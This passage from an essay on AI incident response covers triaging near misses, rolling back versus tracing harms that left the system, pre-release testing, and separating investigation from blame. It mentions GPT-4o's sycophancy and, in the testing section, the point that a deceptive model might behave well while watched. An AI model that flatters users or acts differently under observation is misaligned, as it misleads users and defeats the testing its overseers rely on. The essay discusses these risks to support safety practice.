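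A developer could review every near miss briefly and fully investigate only a few. Suppose, as a rough estimate, that a full investigation takes 30 working days of staff time and a developer has 20 near misses a year. Investigating all of them would take 600 working days, or nearly three full-time employees. Spending half a day on each and fully investigating three would take 100. Those three should be cases in which the next step was irreversible and no planned safeguard stopped it. If an approval request worked as intended and a person refused a dangerous deletion, half a day is probably enough, unless such requests are becoming more frequent.

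Somebody needs the authority to turn the half-day check into a full investigation. OpenAI's staff looked at the agents' message board on 27 June 2026, two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, and advised that nobody needed to stop the run.

### Whether mitigation should still come first

The old order, in which a team mitigates a failure before diagnosing it, is still largely right because most failures are partly reversible. OpenAI was right to change GPT-4o's system prompt on the Sunday night, before it fully understood the sycophancy. The order of work here also begins with stopping whatever a team can stop.

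After a successful rollback, a team can ordinarily write its postmortem later in the week. But if something has left the system, responders have to start tracing it that night, because people are already reading the messages and payments are clearing. To tell which case they are in, responders can ask whether the faulty version sent, published, paid for or decided anything that they can't call back. A hosted chatbot that produced error messages for an hour did not, so the team can still roll it back first and write the postmortem later.

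Tracing and warning do take people away from the repair, as the engineer might object. The worked example gives an idea of how much delay would be acceptable. Once the warning is out, each extra day without the full explanation leads to 10 more harms. The warning prevents 840 harms, so over 180 days it would still be worthwhile if it delayed the explanation by up to 84 days. A real team would have to estimate its own figures, and it should probably put everybody on the repair if two days of work could remove the fault completely.

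### Whether the effort belongs before release

Since so little works after publication, the money may be better spent on testing beforehand. Engineers have traditionally preferred designing out a hazard to responding to accidents, as O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge. In the worked example, the early warning prevents 840 of the 3,000 harms that would occur with the explanation alone. An extra test before release would prevent as many on average if it had a 28% chance of catching the flaw. A good test may well have a higher chance of catching a serious and foreseeable flaw.

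But a developer has to run the test on every model, and needs the warning only for those that go wrong. Some flaws will also get past any test. O'Brien and colleagues point out that some dangers appear only when a model interacts with other systems or hostile users, that a deceptive model might behave well while watched, and that some harms develop slowly. Testing before the next release also does nothing about models people have already downloaded.

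The most valuable preparation for a response takes place before release. A developer can record the hashes of its files, ask large users for a contact address, agree with hosting sites on how to flag a faulty model, and keep a list of the products that depend on it. Without these records, a team would spend the first days after a fault assembling them. They cost little compared with training a model, and listing whom it could warn may show a developer, before it publishes, that it can reach almost none of its users.

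### Blame after irreversible harm

People forgive mistakes more easily when a rollback ends the outage than when somebody has died or lost a home. Victims want to know who was responsible, and courts may have to decide. But the employees who know most about the failure often have the most to fear, and if they stop talking, investigators may miss the facts they need to protect everybody else. O'Brien and colleagues list reputational, financial and legal risks among the reasons a company might hesitate even to restrict a dangerous model.

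Blame can also end an inquiry too soon. Nash argues that naming a single root cause creates an artificial stopping point and can lead to blame. A team that stops once it has traced the dosing error to a careless data engineer won't ask why no test covered children's medicines.

The order of work removes some of this tension, because the early steps require facts that incriminate hardly anyone. On the first day, investigators need to know which version went out and who received it, but not who approved it. Preserving evidence also helps, because a court can later establish much of what happened from the company's logs, weights and messages, and rely less on what a frightened engineer said in the first week.

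In the later stages, it makes sense for one group to investigate the causes and another to assign responsibility, as aviation tries to do. A safety investigator could promise that a candid interview will not lead to dismissal, while a regulator or court gathers its own evidence from the preserved records. But Goodman and colleagues note that the findings of some investigations are likely to become testimony in civil or criminal trials, so investigators should tell people before an interview who may see what they say. The promise should not cover anyone who destroys evidence or hides a known danger, because that would make it safer to hide problems than to be honest about them.

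Redress shouldn't wait for either process. A company can pay for the harm its model caused without deciding which employee was at fault, just as Michigan's agency could refund a wrongly seized tax payment without finding out who had written the rule. Early payment also gives victims less reason to see confidential interviews as a cover-up, though some will still want to know who was responsible.
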